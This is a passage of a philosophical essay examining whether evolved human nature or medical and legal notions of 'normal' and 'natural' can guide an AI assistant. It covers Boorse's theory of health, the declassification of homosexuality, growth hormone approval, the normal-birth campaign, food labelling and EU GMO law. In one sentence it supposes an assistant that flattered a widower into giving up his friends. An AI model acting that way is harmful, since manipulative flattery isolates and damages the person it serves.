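Even a trait that researchers find everywhere may not be an adaptation. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared many supposed adaptations to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up the dome. Any dome on rounded arches leaves spaces like these, but the mosaics fit them so well that the spaces seem designed for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists accepted adaptive stories because they were plausible and, when one story failed, looked for another.

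The teenager's late nights show how easy it is to find such a story. People's body clocks run later in adolescence and earlier in old age. In 2017 David Samson and colleagues recorded the sleep of 33 adults among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, for 20 days and reported that everyone was asleep at once for only 18 minutes in total. They suggested that people of different ages evolved to sleep at different times so that somebody would always be awake to notice danger. This may be true, but the later body clock in adolescence could also be a by-product of puberty, and the Hadza would still have had someone awake most of the night.

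Evolutionary psychologists can reply that a good hypothesis predicts something that other explanations do not, as Cosmides did with the cassava rule. The philosopher David Buller questions even that example in *Adapting Minds* (2005). He argues that the two rules set different logical tasks, because the vowel rule describes the cards while the cassava rule tells people what they must do. People may therefore do better on the second for reasons unrelated to cheating. Defenders answer that people reason differently even about different kinds of rules that tell them what to do. Valerie Stone and colleagues studied a man with brain damage who solved 70% of problems about taking precautions, such as wearing gloves to handle something dangerous, but only 39% of those about cheating. This is a good reply to Buller, though it relies heavily on one patient.

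Buller objects more broadly that nobody knows enough about ancestral life to derive detailed predictions from it. Our ancestors certainly had to avoid disease and raise children. But how a woman should have chosen a mate depended on how people lived, who helped with the children and what other women were doing, and these conditions probably varied from one group to another. Evolution has also continued since the Stone Age, as adults' ability to digest milk shows. Defenders can still reason from the broad problems, but those mostly lead to broad conclusions that the company already knew, such as that parents tend to love their children.

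The philosopher Subrena Smith goes further in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020). She argues that to explain a present-day behaviour by an adaptation, researchers must match the mechanism behind it with one in our ancestors. They have to show that the modern mechanism descends from the ancestral one, that it still does the same job, and that selection favoured the ancestral one for doing that job. Smith calls this the matching problem. She thinks evolutionary psychologists can't solve it, because ancestral minds left no fossils and the same behaviour today could come from general learning.

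A defender can reply that biologists knew what hearts and eyes are for long before they could trace the history of these organs, because the parts fit the job so closely. This is a fair reason not to demand a complete history for every trait. But researchers can dissect an eye, while they usually infer a mental mechanism from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Smith's objection is also weaker for traits we share with related species. Human babies and young monkeys both cry when separated from their mothers, which is good evidence that the response is old, but there is no such comparison for a preference for men with good financial prospects.

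The knowledge premise is therefore most plausible for traits that are very general or shared with other mammals. Dearnaley hopes that very capable AIs will do most of the remaining research, and they might learn much from genomes and comparisons between species. But they can't test people who died 100,000 years ago, so some of the matches Smith asks for may never be available.

### Evolved loyalties

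Even if researchers completed the science, some of what they confirmed would probably be unwelcome. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been grouped by which of two painters they preferred. When the boys shared out money, they favoured anonymous members of their own group, and often accepted less for that group if it meant a bigger lead over the other one. Favouring one's own group is plausibly an adaptation, and helping one's group is among the seven values that Curry and his colleagues found nearly everywhere. An assistant that took its standard from such findings could therefore have a reason to help a customer keep a foreign family from renting the house next door.

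A commenter on Dearnaley's post objected that taking values from evolutionary psychology is likely to lead to tribalism. Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah, but replied that in a world of eight billion people and several nuclear powers, it makes sense to count the whole species and its pets as one tribe. He argued that the instinct to think of a tribe as a small group is now maladaptive. *Constitutional AI Alignment* adds that people have extended moral concern from small alliances of tribes to nations and then to most of humanity. Dearnaley thinks trade and weapons of mass destruction have made this wider concern necessary.

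His conclusion is surely right, but he doesn't derive it from evolved values. Wanting to avoid nuclear war is a good reason to treat foreigners decently, and it would be just as good a reason if our ancestors had been solitary. Small loyalties are also probably not always maladaptive in the biologist's sense, since people who seize their neighbours' land may leave more descendants than those who share it. The commenter similarly observed that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other now.

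Tribal feeling and love for one's children both evolved, but hardly anyone thinks the assistant should discount love for one's children. We therefore need some further standard, such as the harm that each does, to discount one and keep the other. A defender might still argue that tribal feeling deserves less weight because we can see how it evolved, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines how arguments of this kind bear on AI. The assistant should refuse to help keep the foreign family out because of what that would do to them, however natural the customer's feelings are.

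### What to do about the sweets

Mismatch raises the same problem within a single person. Dearnaley expects an AI that has studied evolutionary psychology to ask what it should do about people who love sugar and fat and then develop diabetes. It could respect their tastes and let them eat themselves to death, or serve the tastes they would have if evolution had fitted them perfectly to modern life. It could also find some compromise, or invent better drugs to reduce their appetites.

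Dearnaley says evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this question, because it is best at predicting what happens once a species has adapted to its environment. He looks instead at what societies do. They let people do as they like when little is at stake, and turn to warning labels, nagging and shame as the danger grows. Most people want some of this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. *Constitutional AI Alignment* makes a similar point about appetite-reducing GLP-1 drugs, which people invented and many now choose to take. Dearnaley thinks our ability to reflect on and change our desires is itself an adaptation. He would therefore have the AI discuss with us what our idealised preferences would be when a harmful mismatch has no easy fix.

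This is very close to CEV, as another commenter pointed out, and Dearnaley accepted that calling his proposal an alternative was an oversimplification. He still thinks that evolutionary psychology gives an AI a firmer starting point. That may be so, but in the case of the teenager's sweets, the answer comes from what she would want on reflection. The fact that reflection evolved is no reason to put it above her craving, because the craving evolved too.

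Dearnaley adds to CEV the condition that we also imagine ourselves "more evolved", at least up to a point. This seems to make the standard worse. Someone better adapted to modern life, in the biological sense, might dislike contraception and want eight children, and would be unlikely to enter a convent. Diabetes often develops after people have had their children, so selection might do little to remove the taste for sugar that contributes to it. The condition could therefore give the assistant more reason to discourage the nun's celibacy than to limit the teenager's sweets. If the assistant does limit the sweets, it should be because too many would harm the teenager and because she would probably agree to the limit if she thought about it.

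## People who differ from the species norm

Too many sweets would harm almost any teenager, so the company could give its assistant a rule about sweets without knowing much about the customer. The reach premise is similar but applies to human nature in general. It holds that if something is part of human nature, there is a reason to provide it to each person the assistant serves. The nun and the autistic adult give us reason to doubt this, because most accounts of human nature include sex and companionship, but the nun wants no sex and the autistic adult wants little companionship.

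### Rare, abnormal or harmful

When people call someone deviant, they may mean that the person is statistically rare, that some part of the person's body or mind is not doing its biological job, or that the person harms others. These come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | Rare? | Functionally abnormal? | Harmful to others? | Harmful to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handedness | Yes, about one person in ten | No | No | Hardly, apart from awkward tools |
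| Tooth decay in later life | No, nearly everyone has some | Yes | No | Yes, if it hurts or costs them teeth |
| Psychopathy | Yes | Disputed | Often | Sometimes, for instance if it leads to prison |
| Lifelong celibacy | Yes | No, if the ability is intact | No | Depends on whether they want it |

Psychopaths feel little remorse or concern for other people. Many psychiatrists think psychopathy results from something going wrong in development, but some evolutionary psychologists suspect that natural selection has maintained it as a strategy that works when few people use it. In 2021 Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues pooled earlier studies of handedness, because left-handedness is more common in some disorders of brain development. They found no clear overall link with psychopathy, which is modest evidence for the evolutionary explanation. Under either explanation, a psychopath who swindles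 someone wrongs that person, and an AI assistant has the same reason not to help.

The last column matters most to an assistant deciding what to provide for someone, and we can't infer it from the other three.

### Boorse's account of health

A defender of the reach premise would do best to rely on functional abnormality, which sounds factual and is less crude than rarity. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, gives the best-known account of it, in four steps:

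1. The *reference class* is a natural class of organisms that share a functional design. In practice this means people of the same sex and age group.
2. The *normal function* of a part or process is what it typically contributes, in that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
3. *Health* means that every part is ready to carry out all its normal functions when they are called for, at least as efficiently as is typical for the class.
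4. A *disease* is a kind of internal state that makes a part less able than is typical to carry out one or more of these functions.

For example, the lens of the eye typically helps people survive by focusing light on the retina. If a woman of forty has a cataract, her lens focuses light much less well than those of other women her age, so she has a disease. Efficiency above the typical range is healthy, so a distance runner's heart is not diseased. Boorse admits that the exact lower limit of the range is a matter of convention.

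The account deals well with most of the cases in the table. Left-handedness is rare but impairs no function. Barnes explains in *Disability, Health, and Normal Function* that celibate people are healthy on Boorse's view because health depends on whether they could reproduce, not whether they do. Tooth decay is harder because nearly everyone has it, which makes it look typical. Boorse answers that people's teeth decay in different places, so at any particular spot most people's teeth are sound and decay is below the norm. For damage spread evenly through the population, such as lung irritation from polluted air, he suggests an extra clause that counts it as disease if the environment caused it.

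Boorse's account leaves open whether a disease makes someone worse off and whether doctors should treat it. Cowpox is a disease, but it could save a person's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight could keep a man out of the infantry. People can also be badly off without being diseased. Being short may trouble someone more than a minor allergy does, although only the allergy is a disease. So even if Boorse is right about what disease is, the assistant would still have to find out whether a disease was harming its customer.

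### Who belongs in the comparison?

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that Boorse's definition of disease depends on a value judgement. Suppose a heavy drinker's liver works badly for a man his age, but about as well as the livers of other heavy drinkers. Boorse needs to compare him with men his age, but he can't justify this by saying that heavy drinkers are unhealthy, because health is what he is trying to define.

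Kingma argues that Boorse's phrase about a natural class with a uniform design doesn't justify grouping people by age and sex but not by disease. Diseases occur in nature as much as ages and sexes do. People with a genetic syndrome can look so alike that doctors recognise the syndrome at once. Genes are responsible for Huntington's disease as well as for being male.

Kingma then imagines a rival theory that is just like Boorse's but also sorts people by sexual orientation. Boorse compares a gay man with all men of his age, finds that his sexuality interferes with reproduction, and concludes that he has a disease. Under the rival theory, the comparison is with other gay men, and he is healthy. Kingma argues that no empirical fact shows which comparison is correct.

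Kingma expects Boorse to reply, as he did to a similar objection, that he is describing the concept of health that doctors already use. By analogy, choosing to build a house of wood rather than concrete is a value judgement, but "wood" and "concrete" are still factual terms. Boorse later added that rival concepts of health exist only "in the minds of philosophers". Kingma can accept that his theory is factual once the reference classes are fixed. But she argues that someone who wants to know whether homosexuality is a disease learns nothing from the theory, because the choice of reference classes already settled the question.

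Boorse's reply depends on what doctors do, which we can check. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, describes how they diagnose osteoporosis, or weak bones. Almost everyone's bones become less dense with age, so Boorse's theory would compare an old woman with other old women. Doctors instead compare her with young women, and diagnose osteoporosis if her bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below their average. They compare older men with young women too. Binney finds that doctors chose this comparison because it helps them predict who will break a bone.

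Boorse has suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case old people could rightly be compared with young adults. He concedes that this would make menopause a disease. His suggestion also doesn't explain why doctors compare men with women. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) adds that doctors who assess children's bones adjust the comparison based on what they already know about health and disease.

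Kingma's arguments are still disputed, and Werkhoven's *Health and Reference Classes* concludes that they do not undermine theories like Boorse's. But designers of AI systems face Kingma's question whatever the right theory of disease is. *Justificatory explanations in machine learning* applies it to snoring, which is more common among people with obesity, so the same snoring may be normal for that group and abnormal for the general population. Similarly, the autistic adult has much less company than most women her age but perhaps about as much as most autistic women, and neither comparison shows whether she has enough.

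### How homosexuality left the manual

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder in the first edition of its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* in 1952, and employers and officials used the diagnosis as a reason to deny gay people their rights. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, explains that psychiatrists had based their theories mostly on patients who had come to them for treatment. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker tested 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. American psychiatrists mostly ignored research like this until gay activists disrupted the Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

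In December 1973 the American Psychiatric Association's trustees voted to remove homosexuality from its list of disorders. According to Time's *An Instant Cure*, thirteen voted for the change and two abstained. Opponents then demanded a referendum of the members, and 58% of the 10,000 who voted upheld the decision. The opponents complained that a vote can't decide a scientific question. They were right about that, but the psychiatrists also had to decide what a list of disorders was for, and no study could have settled that.

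In the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer proposed that a condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or comes with a general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were content and functioned well, so he concluded that homosexuality was not a disorder. He argued that if falling short of what society considers optimal were enough, psychiatrists would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism and revolutionary behaviour as disorders. He explicitly declined to say that homosexuality was "normal", because his test did not depend on whether it was.

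Spitzer's test was a great improvement, but one of its weaknesses is that a person's distress may come from how other people treat them. The manual kept a diagnosis for people who were unhappy about being gay. It dropped the last version of it only in 1987, after critics had asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race were mentally ill too. Spitzer later argued, in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, that the real issue was a value judgement about heterosexuality.

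The test also leaves out harm to others, and Spitzer allowed that mild voyeurism might not count as a disorder. It can miss harm to the person as well. If the widower's assistant has flattered him into giving up his friends, he may still feel no distress and run his household well.

### Different ways of functioning

The philosopher Ron Amundson thinks that biology doesn't support the idea of a normal or correct way to function. In *Against Normal Function* (2000), he separates how well people do something from the way they do it. Someone in a wheelchair may get to work as quickly as someone who walks. Amundson also points out that development is flexible. In 1942 the Dutch anatomist E. J. Slijper described a goat that was born without front legs and learned to hop on its hind legs, and its bones and muscles had grown to suit. Amundson concludes that the disadvantages of being "abnormal"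 come from social judgements about which differences are acceptable.

Barnes raises a related objection using Boorse's own theory. Boorse treats deafness as a clear case of disease, but deaf people can live as long as hearing people and have as many children. Boorse can answer that a deaf person's ears still don't do what ears typically do. Deafness then still counts as a disease, but we can no longer say what it prevents a deaf person from achieving.

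Supporters of neurodiversity apply this kind of argument to minds. They regard autism and other minority ways of thinking as a healthy part of human variety, and draw on the "social model" of disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* quotes a British group that argued in 1976 that society disables people with impairments by excluding them. The history of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, gives this view some support. Deafness was once so common on parts of the island that hearing people learned sign language too, and deaf islanders took part in ordinary life. An autistic office worker may likewise need a quiet room more than treatment.

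*Neurodiversity and the Social Ecology of Mental Functions* (Chapman, 2021) argues that the neurodiversity movement needs its own account of mental function, and proposes an ecological one that looks beyond the individual to the groups people belong to. This account may be better than the species norm at describing how different minds work together, but it is no better as a guide to what someone needs. For example, an insomniac might be useful to a camp as a night watch and still want to sleep.

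Some conditions harm people in any society. Rabies nearly always kills within days once symptoms appear, and severe depression would be terrible even if nobody thought less of people who had it. The difficulties of autism depend on a person's surroundings to different degrees. Some autistic people have epilepsy or injure themselves, while others suffer mainly from noise and other people's expectations. Someone can want treatment for her epilepsy without wanting to be less autistic, so an AI assistant can't tell which difficulties to help with just from knowing that a customer is autistic.

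Knowing that society is to blame for a person's difficulties doesn't settle what to do about them. Nelson's *Understanding Autism* gives a limited defence of selecting against autism, arguing that the choice may reflect an unjust world rather than a judgement about autistic people. Many supporters of neurodiversity would reject that conclusion, since changing the world seems a better response. An AI assistant can't get a noisy supermarket redesigned this week, but it can help an autistic shopper by finding out when the shop is quiet.

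Veit (2025), in *Why the concepts of health and disease*, reports that more philosophers now defend hybrid accounts of health and disease, which combine different approaches to defining them. Jerome Wakefield, in a well-known example, defines a disorder as a dysfunction that does harm. By this definition, rabies is a disorder, but a happy deaf person may not have one. For an assistant, though, the harm matters more than the dysfunction, because teething and childbirth are normal processes that hurt enough to give anyone a reason to help.

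### Hardly anyone is typical

The nun and the autistic adult may be less exceptional than they seem, because a norm that fits most people on each trait can fit far fewer on all of them. Suppose that 95% of people are typical on each of *n* traits, and that the traits are independent, meaning that being unusual in one respect makes a person no more or less likely to be unusual in another. The share of people who are typical on all *n* traits is then 0.95ⁿ, which falls quickly as *n* grows.

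Real traits are often correlated. For instance, autistic people are more likely than others to be very sensitive to noise and to sleep badly. This correlation concentrates unusual traits in fewer people, so more people are typical on every trait. Suppose that one person in ten has a 23% chance of being unusual on each trait and everyone else has a 3% chance. On average, 5% of people are still unusual on each trait (0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%). In the extreme case, the same 5% of people are unusual on every trait.

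| Number of traits | Typical on all, if traits are independent | Typical on all, if unusual traits cluster as above | Typical on all, if the same people are always unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 67% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 49% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 20% | 95% |

So even if unusual traits fairly often cluster in the same people, four people in five are unusual in at least one of 50 respects. In a 1952 study of more than 4,000 US Air Force men, Gilbert Daniels found that none was close to average on all ten body measurements he considered, even though such measurements are correlated.

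Boorse accepts that possibly no frog is a perfect specimen of its species, because the textbook frog is a composite of many. This is a problem for an assistant that tries to bring its customers closer to the norm, since it would find something to correct in most of them. A defender of the standard could limit the assistant to correcting differences that impair a function. That would exclude left-handedness but still include slight colour blindness, which many people hardly notice.

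### Can human nature allow for variation?

Natural law theorists and Aristotelians can reply that they never expected everyone to be alike. A statement like "The wolf hunts in packs" allows for exceptions, and Aquinas thought that some people could serve humankind without having children. In the comments on the LessWrong series about natural law and AI, one reader objected that organs and activities have many overlapping functions, and that human culture would be poorer if all minds conformed to a single norm. The author agreed that functions overlap, but replied that natural law accommodates variation. On this view, differences in temperament, cognitive style and sociability express human nature rather than violate it.

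This reply is humane, and it means that the autistic adult need not count as defective. But psychopathy is also a difference in temperament and cognitive style. If it falls outside the permitted variation because psychopaths hurt people, then harm separates a variation from a defect. If the reason is instead that some mental function has failed, we have to say whose minds we are comparing with the psychopath's, and Kingma's objection applies again.

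Another reply is that a defect in one respect need not make a life bad. Foot could say that a deaf woman's hearing is defective and that she lives better than most people who can hear. Both can surely be true, and accepting this makes the word "defect" much less insulting. It also means that finding a defect does not by itself give an assistant a reason to do anything about it.

These replies still leave a loose standard. Friendship and knowledge may be good for people in general, but the amount and form that suit each person vary a great deal. An assistant using this standard would notice if a customer had nobody to confide in, but wouldn't worry about how rarely she gave dinner parties. The standard is useful for deciding what to look into, but not for predicting what the assistant will find.

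### What the norm can tell an assistant

The nun's celibacy is rare, but it impairs no function and harms nobody. Another customer might be celibate and miserable because he can't find a partner. He is no further from the species norm than she is, but the assistant has a reason to help only him look for a partner, because celibacy affects them differently.

A species norm can also change while a person's good stays the same. Boorse points out that if human beings could regrow lost limbs, someone who couldn't would count as diseased, though his body would be just as it is now. If painful arthritis became universal, it would hurt as much as before. Other people's abilities do sometimes affect how well we live. Being unable to read, for example, is worse where everyone else can. But we can explain that harm without mentioning the norm, by saying that the person can't fill in a form or follow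 a sign.

Norms are still useful as evidence. Doctors diagnosing osteoporosis compare an old woman's bone density with young women's because the result helps to predict fractures. But many people with low bone density never break a bone, and some with normal density do, so doctors have developed tools that also include other risk factors. They would have had no reason to look for a better predictor if matching young women's bones were the goal.

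The reach premise is therefore too strong. Because people in general need company, the assistant has a reason to find out whether a particular customer lacks it, but not always a reason to provide more. Most people who saw as few others as the autistic adult does would be lonely, so it makes sense to ask her whether she is. She could be mistaken about herself, as the widower may be, and a diagnosis of autism wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show that visitors would help. If she is reliably more cheerful after a quiet week than after a busy one, the assistant should not try to fill her evenings with company.

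## Natural and normal as standards in medicine and law

Nobody can study every customer as closely as the assistant would have to study the autistic adult, so the company may still hope that human nature will settle most ordinary questions, which is the guidance premise. Doctors, regulators and judges have long worked under rules that use the words "natural" and "normal", and we can look at how much guidance those words gave them. Some of these rules are about food or plants, so they only test whether officials can apply the word and tell us little about human nature.

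### Treatment and enhancement

Health services can't pay for everything a doctor could do for someone. In 1985 the American philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that they should pay for what keeps people functioning normally. His argument extends John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. Society owes each person a fair share of the opportunities open to its members, given that person's talents and skills.
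2. Disease and disability reduce a person's share.
3. Medical care can protect or restore it by keeping the person as close as possible to normal functioning.
4. So society owes people this care.

Daniels largely accepts Boorse's account of disease as a failure of normal function. His paper *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000) counts care for a disease or disability as treatment, and improving a normal condition as enhancement. The duty in step 4 covers only treatment. In practice, according to the editorial *Ethical Issues in Enhancement*, a woman who has lost a breast may have it rebuilt, but enlarging a healthy breast isn't medically necessary. The decision depends on the medical cause of the condition, regardless of how much the person suffers from it.

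In 1990 the paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost described two boys whose cases challenge this rule. Johnny and Billy are both eleven and will probably grow to about 160 cm (5 feet 3 inches). Johnny's parents are of average height, but a brain tumour has left him without enough growth hormone. Billy has normal hormone levels and very short parents. Hormone injections might make either boy taller, but under the rule society would owe them only to Johnny, because his would count as treatment and Billy's as enhancement.

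But Daniels's reason for caring about normal functioning applies to both boys. He wants to protect people's opportunities, and an employer may turn down a short man whether or not a hormone deficiency made him short. Allen and Fost thought doctors should decide whom to treat by how disabling the shortness was, whatever its cause. According to The New Atlantis (2005), the drug companies Genentech and Eli Lilly also argued that it was unfair to treat one group of short children and not another. They stood to sell a lot more growth hormone, but the argument is still a good one.

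Daniels accepts that his line can look arbitrary in a case like this. He defends it as a rule that people with different ideas of a good life can all apply, and he worries that without it a health service would have to make up for every natural disadvantage. This worry about budgets is reasonable, but it justifies normal functioning only as a convenient place to stop paying, and a richer society could stop somewhere else. The line is also less clear than it looks, because repeat tests for hormone deficiency often give different results and the cutoff for deficiency is a convention.

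### The shortest 1.2%

On 25 July 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lilly's growth hormone, Humatrope, for short children who had no deficiency. The news report *U.S. OKs Hormone for Short Kids* (2003) gives the limit as the shortest 1.2% of children. The label on Eli Lilly's website, which is still current although Lilly stops distributing the drug at the end of December 2026, puts it in terms of standard deviations. A child must be more than 2.25 of them below the average height for their age and sex, and must be growing too slowly to reach the "normal range" as an adult. If heights follow a bell curve, the two figures agree:

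P(*Z* < −2.25) ≈ 0.012

Here *Z* is a child's distance from the average in standard deviations. Billy's predicted adult height is about 2.4 standard deviations below the average for American men, so he would probably qualify if he is equally short for his age now.

The FDA had dropped Daniels's line but kept the word "normal". It cautioned that growth hormone was not for normal children who wanted a few extra inches, and its head of endocrinology, David Orloff, told reporters, "This is not cosmetic use", as the Los Angeles Times' *FDA OKs Growth Hormone for Short Kids* reported. Since the children approved for treatment were healthy, "normal" could no longer mean free of disease and now meant close enough to average height.

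This rule is easy to apply, and different doctors should get the same answer. But a child's place on a bell curve doesn't show whether he needs help. A boy who is 2.20 standard deviations below the mean height for his age is only about a third of a centimetre taller than a boy who is 2.25 below, and that difference probably doesn't matter to his life. The rule would pick out 1.2% of children even in a population where everyone was tall. If the drug worked for everyone below the line, other children would become the shortest, and the next set of growth charts would put some of them below the line.

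In Pink Sheet's *Commissioner McClellan sizes up Humatrope* (2003), the FDA's commissioner, Mark McClellan, denied that the approval involved any philosophical judgement about being short and said the question was whether the drug was safe and effective for its intended use. But somebody had to judge that one to three inches of extra height might be worth up to six injections a week for years. The evidence that shortness harms healthy children was weak. In 2004 David Sandberg and colleagues reported that height made hardly any difference to how nearly 1,000 American schoolchildren got on with their classmates. A boy who is bullied about his height may still be miserable, but the cut-off treats him the same as an equally short boy who is happy. Lilly expected only about a tenth of the 400,000 eligible children to have the injections, partly because many families wouldn't want them, so which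 children were treated would depend a lot on their families' judgement.

### The campaign for normal birth

British midwives used "normal" as a goal, which proved more dangerous than using it to ration a drug. The Royal College of Midwives, their professional body and trade union, began its Campaign for Normal Birth in 2005. Caesareans and forceps save lives but carry risks, and many midwives thought hospitals used them too readily. According to ScienceAlert's *Midwife organisation has ruled to finally stop pushing for normal births*, the campaign aimed to reduce unnecessary medical intervention, not to promote natural birth whatever the risks.

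Independent Nurse's *Royal College of Midwives clarifies 'normal births' stance* explains that a "normal" birth was one without medical interventions. In 2007 the Royal College of Midwives and several other organisations agreed on a definition precise enough for hospitals to count normal births. It excluded births that involved induction, instruments, a caesarean, or an epidural, spinal or general anaesthetic, but included births after which the mother bled heavily or the baby went into intensive care. A hospital could therefore increase its share of normal births without making birth safer.

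In 2015 an inquiry led by the doctor Bill Kirkup reported on Furness General Hospital, part of the Morecambe Bay health trust in north-west England. It found serious failures of care in the deaths of three mothers and sixteen babies between 2004 and 2013, and judged that one of the mothers and eleven of the babies should have lived. A small group of dominant midwives had pursued normal childbirth "at any cost", and staff sometimes failed to call in doctors when a birth became risky.

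Donna Ockenden, a midwife, reported in 2022 on a larger inquiry into maternity care at the Shrewsbury and Telford hospital trust, in the west of England. Her team reviewed the care of nearly 1,500 families, mostly between 2000 and 2019, and concluded that 201 babies would or might have survived with better care. The trust had performed far fewer caesareans than the national average, and outsiders had praised it for this. Ockenden found that reluctance to perform them had contributed to deaths and injuries.

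Neither inquiry blamed ideas about birth alone. Midwives and doctors had worked together badly, and managers had failed to learn from earlier deaths. The College's campaign can't have caused all the harm, because some of it happened before 2005. But a midwife who sees a caesarean as a failure has a reason to wait when she should call a surgeon, and a low caesarean rate made the waiting look like good care. Shortly before Ockenden reported, NHS England told hospitals to stop judging their performance by total caesarean rates.

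The College had already given up its slogan. The Royal College of Midwives' *Statement on RCM's Better Births Initiative* (2017) dates the end of the campaign to 2014, when a broader programme replaced it, although the website mentioned the campaign until May 2017. Newspapers noticed that summer, and the College explained that it did not want women to feel they had failed if they did not have a normal birth (Vaughan, *Natural childbirth*, 2017). It now used the term "physiological birth", which does not imply that other mothers are abnormal but still describes the process of birth rather than its outcome.

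The dispute continues. In June 2026 Ockenden published a review of maternity services in Nottingham, which *Ockenden report reveals devastating maternity failures* (Barnes, 2026) describes as the largest such inquiry in NHS history. *NHS Maternity Crisis* (GMJ News, 2026) puts the number of potentially preventable deaths at 162 and reports experts' warnings that beliefs about natural birth are still an obstacle to safer care. A week after the Nottingham review appeared, Kirkup told the BBC that he had resigned from a separate government review of maternity care in England because criticism of the drive for normal birth had disappeared from its report days before publication.

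The midwives who started the campaign were right that some interventions are unnecessary, but comparing outcomes is a better way to identify them than asking what is normal. The Birthplace study of 2011 followed nearly 65,000 low-risk births in England. Among women having their first baby, death or serious harm to the baby was more common after a planned home birth (9.3 per 1,000) than after a planned birth in a hospital's obstetric unit (5.3 per 1,000). Among women who had given birth before, there was no clear difference, and those who planned a home birth had fewer interventions. A midwife can use these figures to advise a woman without deciding which kind of birth is normal.

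### Natural remedies and natural food

Slogans about nature appeal to people partly because most of us prefer natural things, even when we have no reason to expect any benefit. In 2004 Paul Rozin and colleagues asked Americans to choose between natural and artificial versions of foods and medicines. Most of those who preferred the natural version still did so when the two were described as equally healthy or effective, and a majority did so even when the two were chemically identical. The preference was weaker for medicines than for foods. In 2016 Brian Meier and Courtney Lappas asked people to imagine needing a drug, and people tended to prefer a natural one to a synthetic one described as equally safe and effective. In 2019 Meier and colleagues offered volunteers a natural or synthetic painkiller as a thank-you gift, and 86% in one study and 93% in another chose the natural one.

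Some of these people may not have believed that the two products were the same. Others may have cared where the product came from, as someone may want her grandmother's ring and not a perfect copy. There is nothing wrong with that preference, and an assistant choosing between two equally good remedies should buy the one its customer likes. But the preference isn't evidence that people *need* natural remedies.

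Food companies want the word "natural" on their packets. American law forbids misleading labels, so the FDA needs some idea of what shoppers understand by the word. *Use of the Term "Natural" in the Labeling of Human Food Products* (Federal Register, 2015) describes how the agency has tried to work this out. In 1991 the FDA observed that companies used the word to mean different things, and it asked the public whether to define it or ban it. It gave up in 1993 because none of the comments offered a specific direction to follow. It has kept an informal policy that a food is natural if it contains nothing artificial or synthetic that people would not normally expect to find in it.

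This is not much help, since "artificial" is about as hard to define as "natural", and what people expect depends on what companies have been selling them. FDA's *Use of the Term Natural on Food Labeling* adds that the agency did not have pesticides in mind when it made the policy, and did not consider whether "natural" should imply any health benefit. But in a survey of over 1,000 adults for the campaign group Consumers Union, 66% thought that "natural" on processed food meant no toxic pesticides, and 64% thought it meant no genetically modified ingredients.

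In 2010 a federal judge hearing one of the resulting lawsuits asked the FDA whether high-fructose corn syrup was natural, and three others later asked about genetically engineered ingredients. The agency declined to answer any of them. It also received three petitions to define the word, including one from a sugar industry group, and a fourth from Consumers Union to ban it. It collected comments again until May 2016 and still has no formal definition.

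The Department of Agriculture, which regulates meat and poultry, has done better by being more specific. "Natural" meat can't contain artificial ingredients or be more than minimally processed, and the department's guidance gives smoking, roasting and freezing as examples of acceptable processes. An inspector can check this, but the rule isn't a guide to health. The World Health Organization's cancer agency concluded in 2015 that processed meat, which includes smoked meat, causes cancer.

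The FDA recently made a related phrase, "no artificial colors", easier to apply. Its regulations treat any added colour as artificial. Cozen O'Connor's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Over "No Artificial Color" Claims* gives the example of a company that coloured pink lemonade with beet juice and so could not use the phrase. FDA's *Letter to the Food Industry on "No Artificial Colors" Labeling Claims* (2026) tells companies that the agency won't act against the claim if the food contains none of the dyes on a particular list, which manufacturers can check. Morgan Lewis' *No Artificial Colors Claims Get More Colorful* (2026) warns that customers can still sue, that some state laws still call every added colour artificial, and that companies must watch for heavy metals in colours from natural sources.

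Critics of industrial food now talk more about "ultra-processed" food, but regulators are having similar trouble defining that term. Beveridge & Diamond's *Food Regulation Developments* points out that the best-known classification ignores nutritional quality, so a nutritious yogurt can count as ultra-processed, and that a definition based on ingredients may classify the same product differently. In August 2026 the US health department sent a proposed definition for final review, according to Haynes Boone's *Proposed UPF Definition Inches Forward as White Paper* (2026).

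### Plants that could have occurred naturally

European law uses naturalness to decide which crops need special checks. Since 2001 it has defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one with genetic material altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. To protect health and the environment, anyone who wants to sell a GMO must first have its risks assessed, and must then label and monitor it.

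Plant breeders had been altering genes for decades before this law by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes mutations at random places. Newer gene-editing tools make small changes at chosen places. A French farmers' union argued that crops from the newer methods should count as GMOs, and the EU's highest court agreed. *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) summarises the court's reasons. Both the old and the new methods change plants in ways that do not occur naturally, so both produce GMOs. But the old methods are exempt because they have a long safety record, while the new ones might carry risks like those of inserting foreign genes. The court therefore used naturalness to decide which plants count as GMOs, and evidence of safety to decide which of those are exempt.

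The ruling dismayed many scientists. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Stefan Jansson, who had grown a gene-edited cabbage and photographed it before and after the ruling. It was the same plant, but now it was a GMO, and he wondered whether he had to remove it. His point is fair, but it can make sense to regulate a plant because of how it was made if regulators know little about the method.

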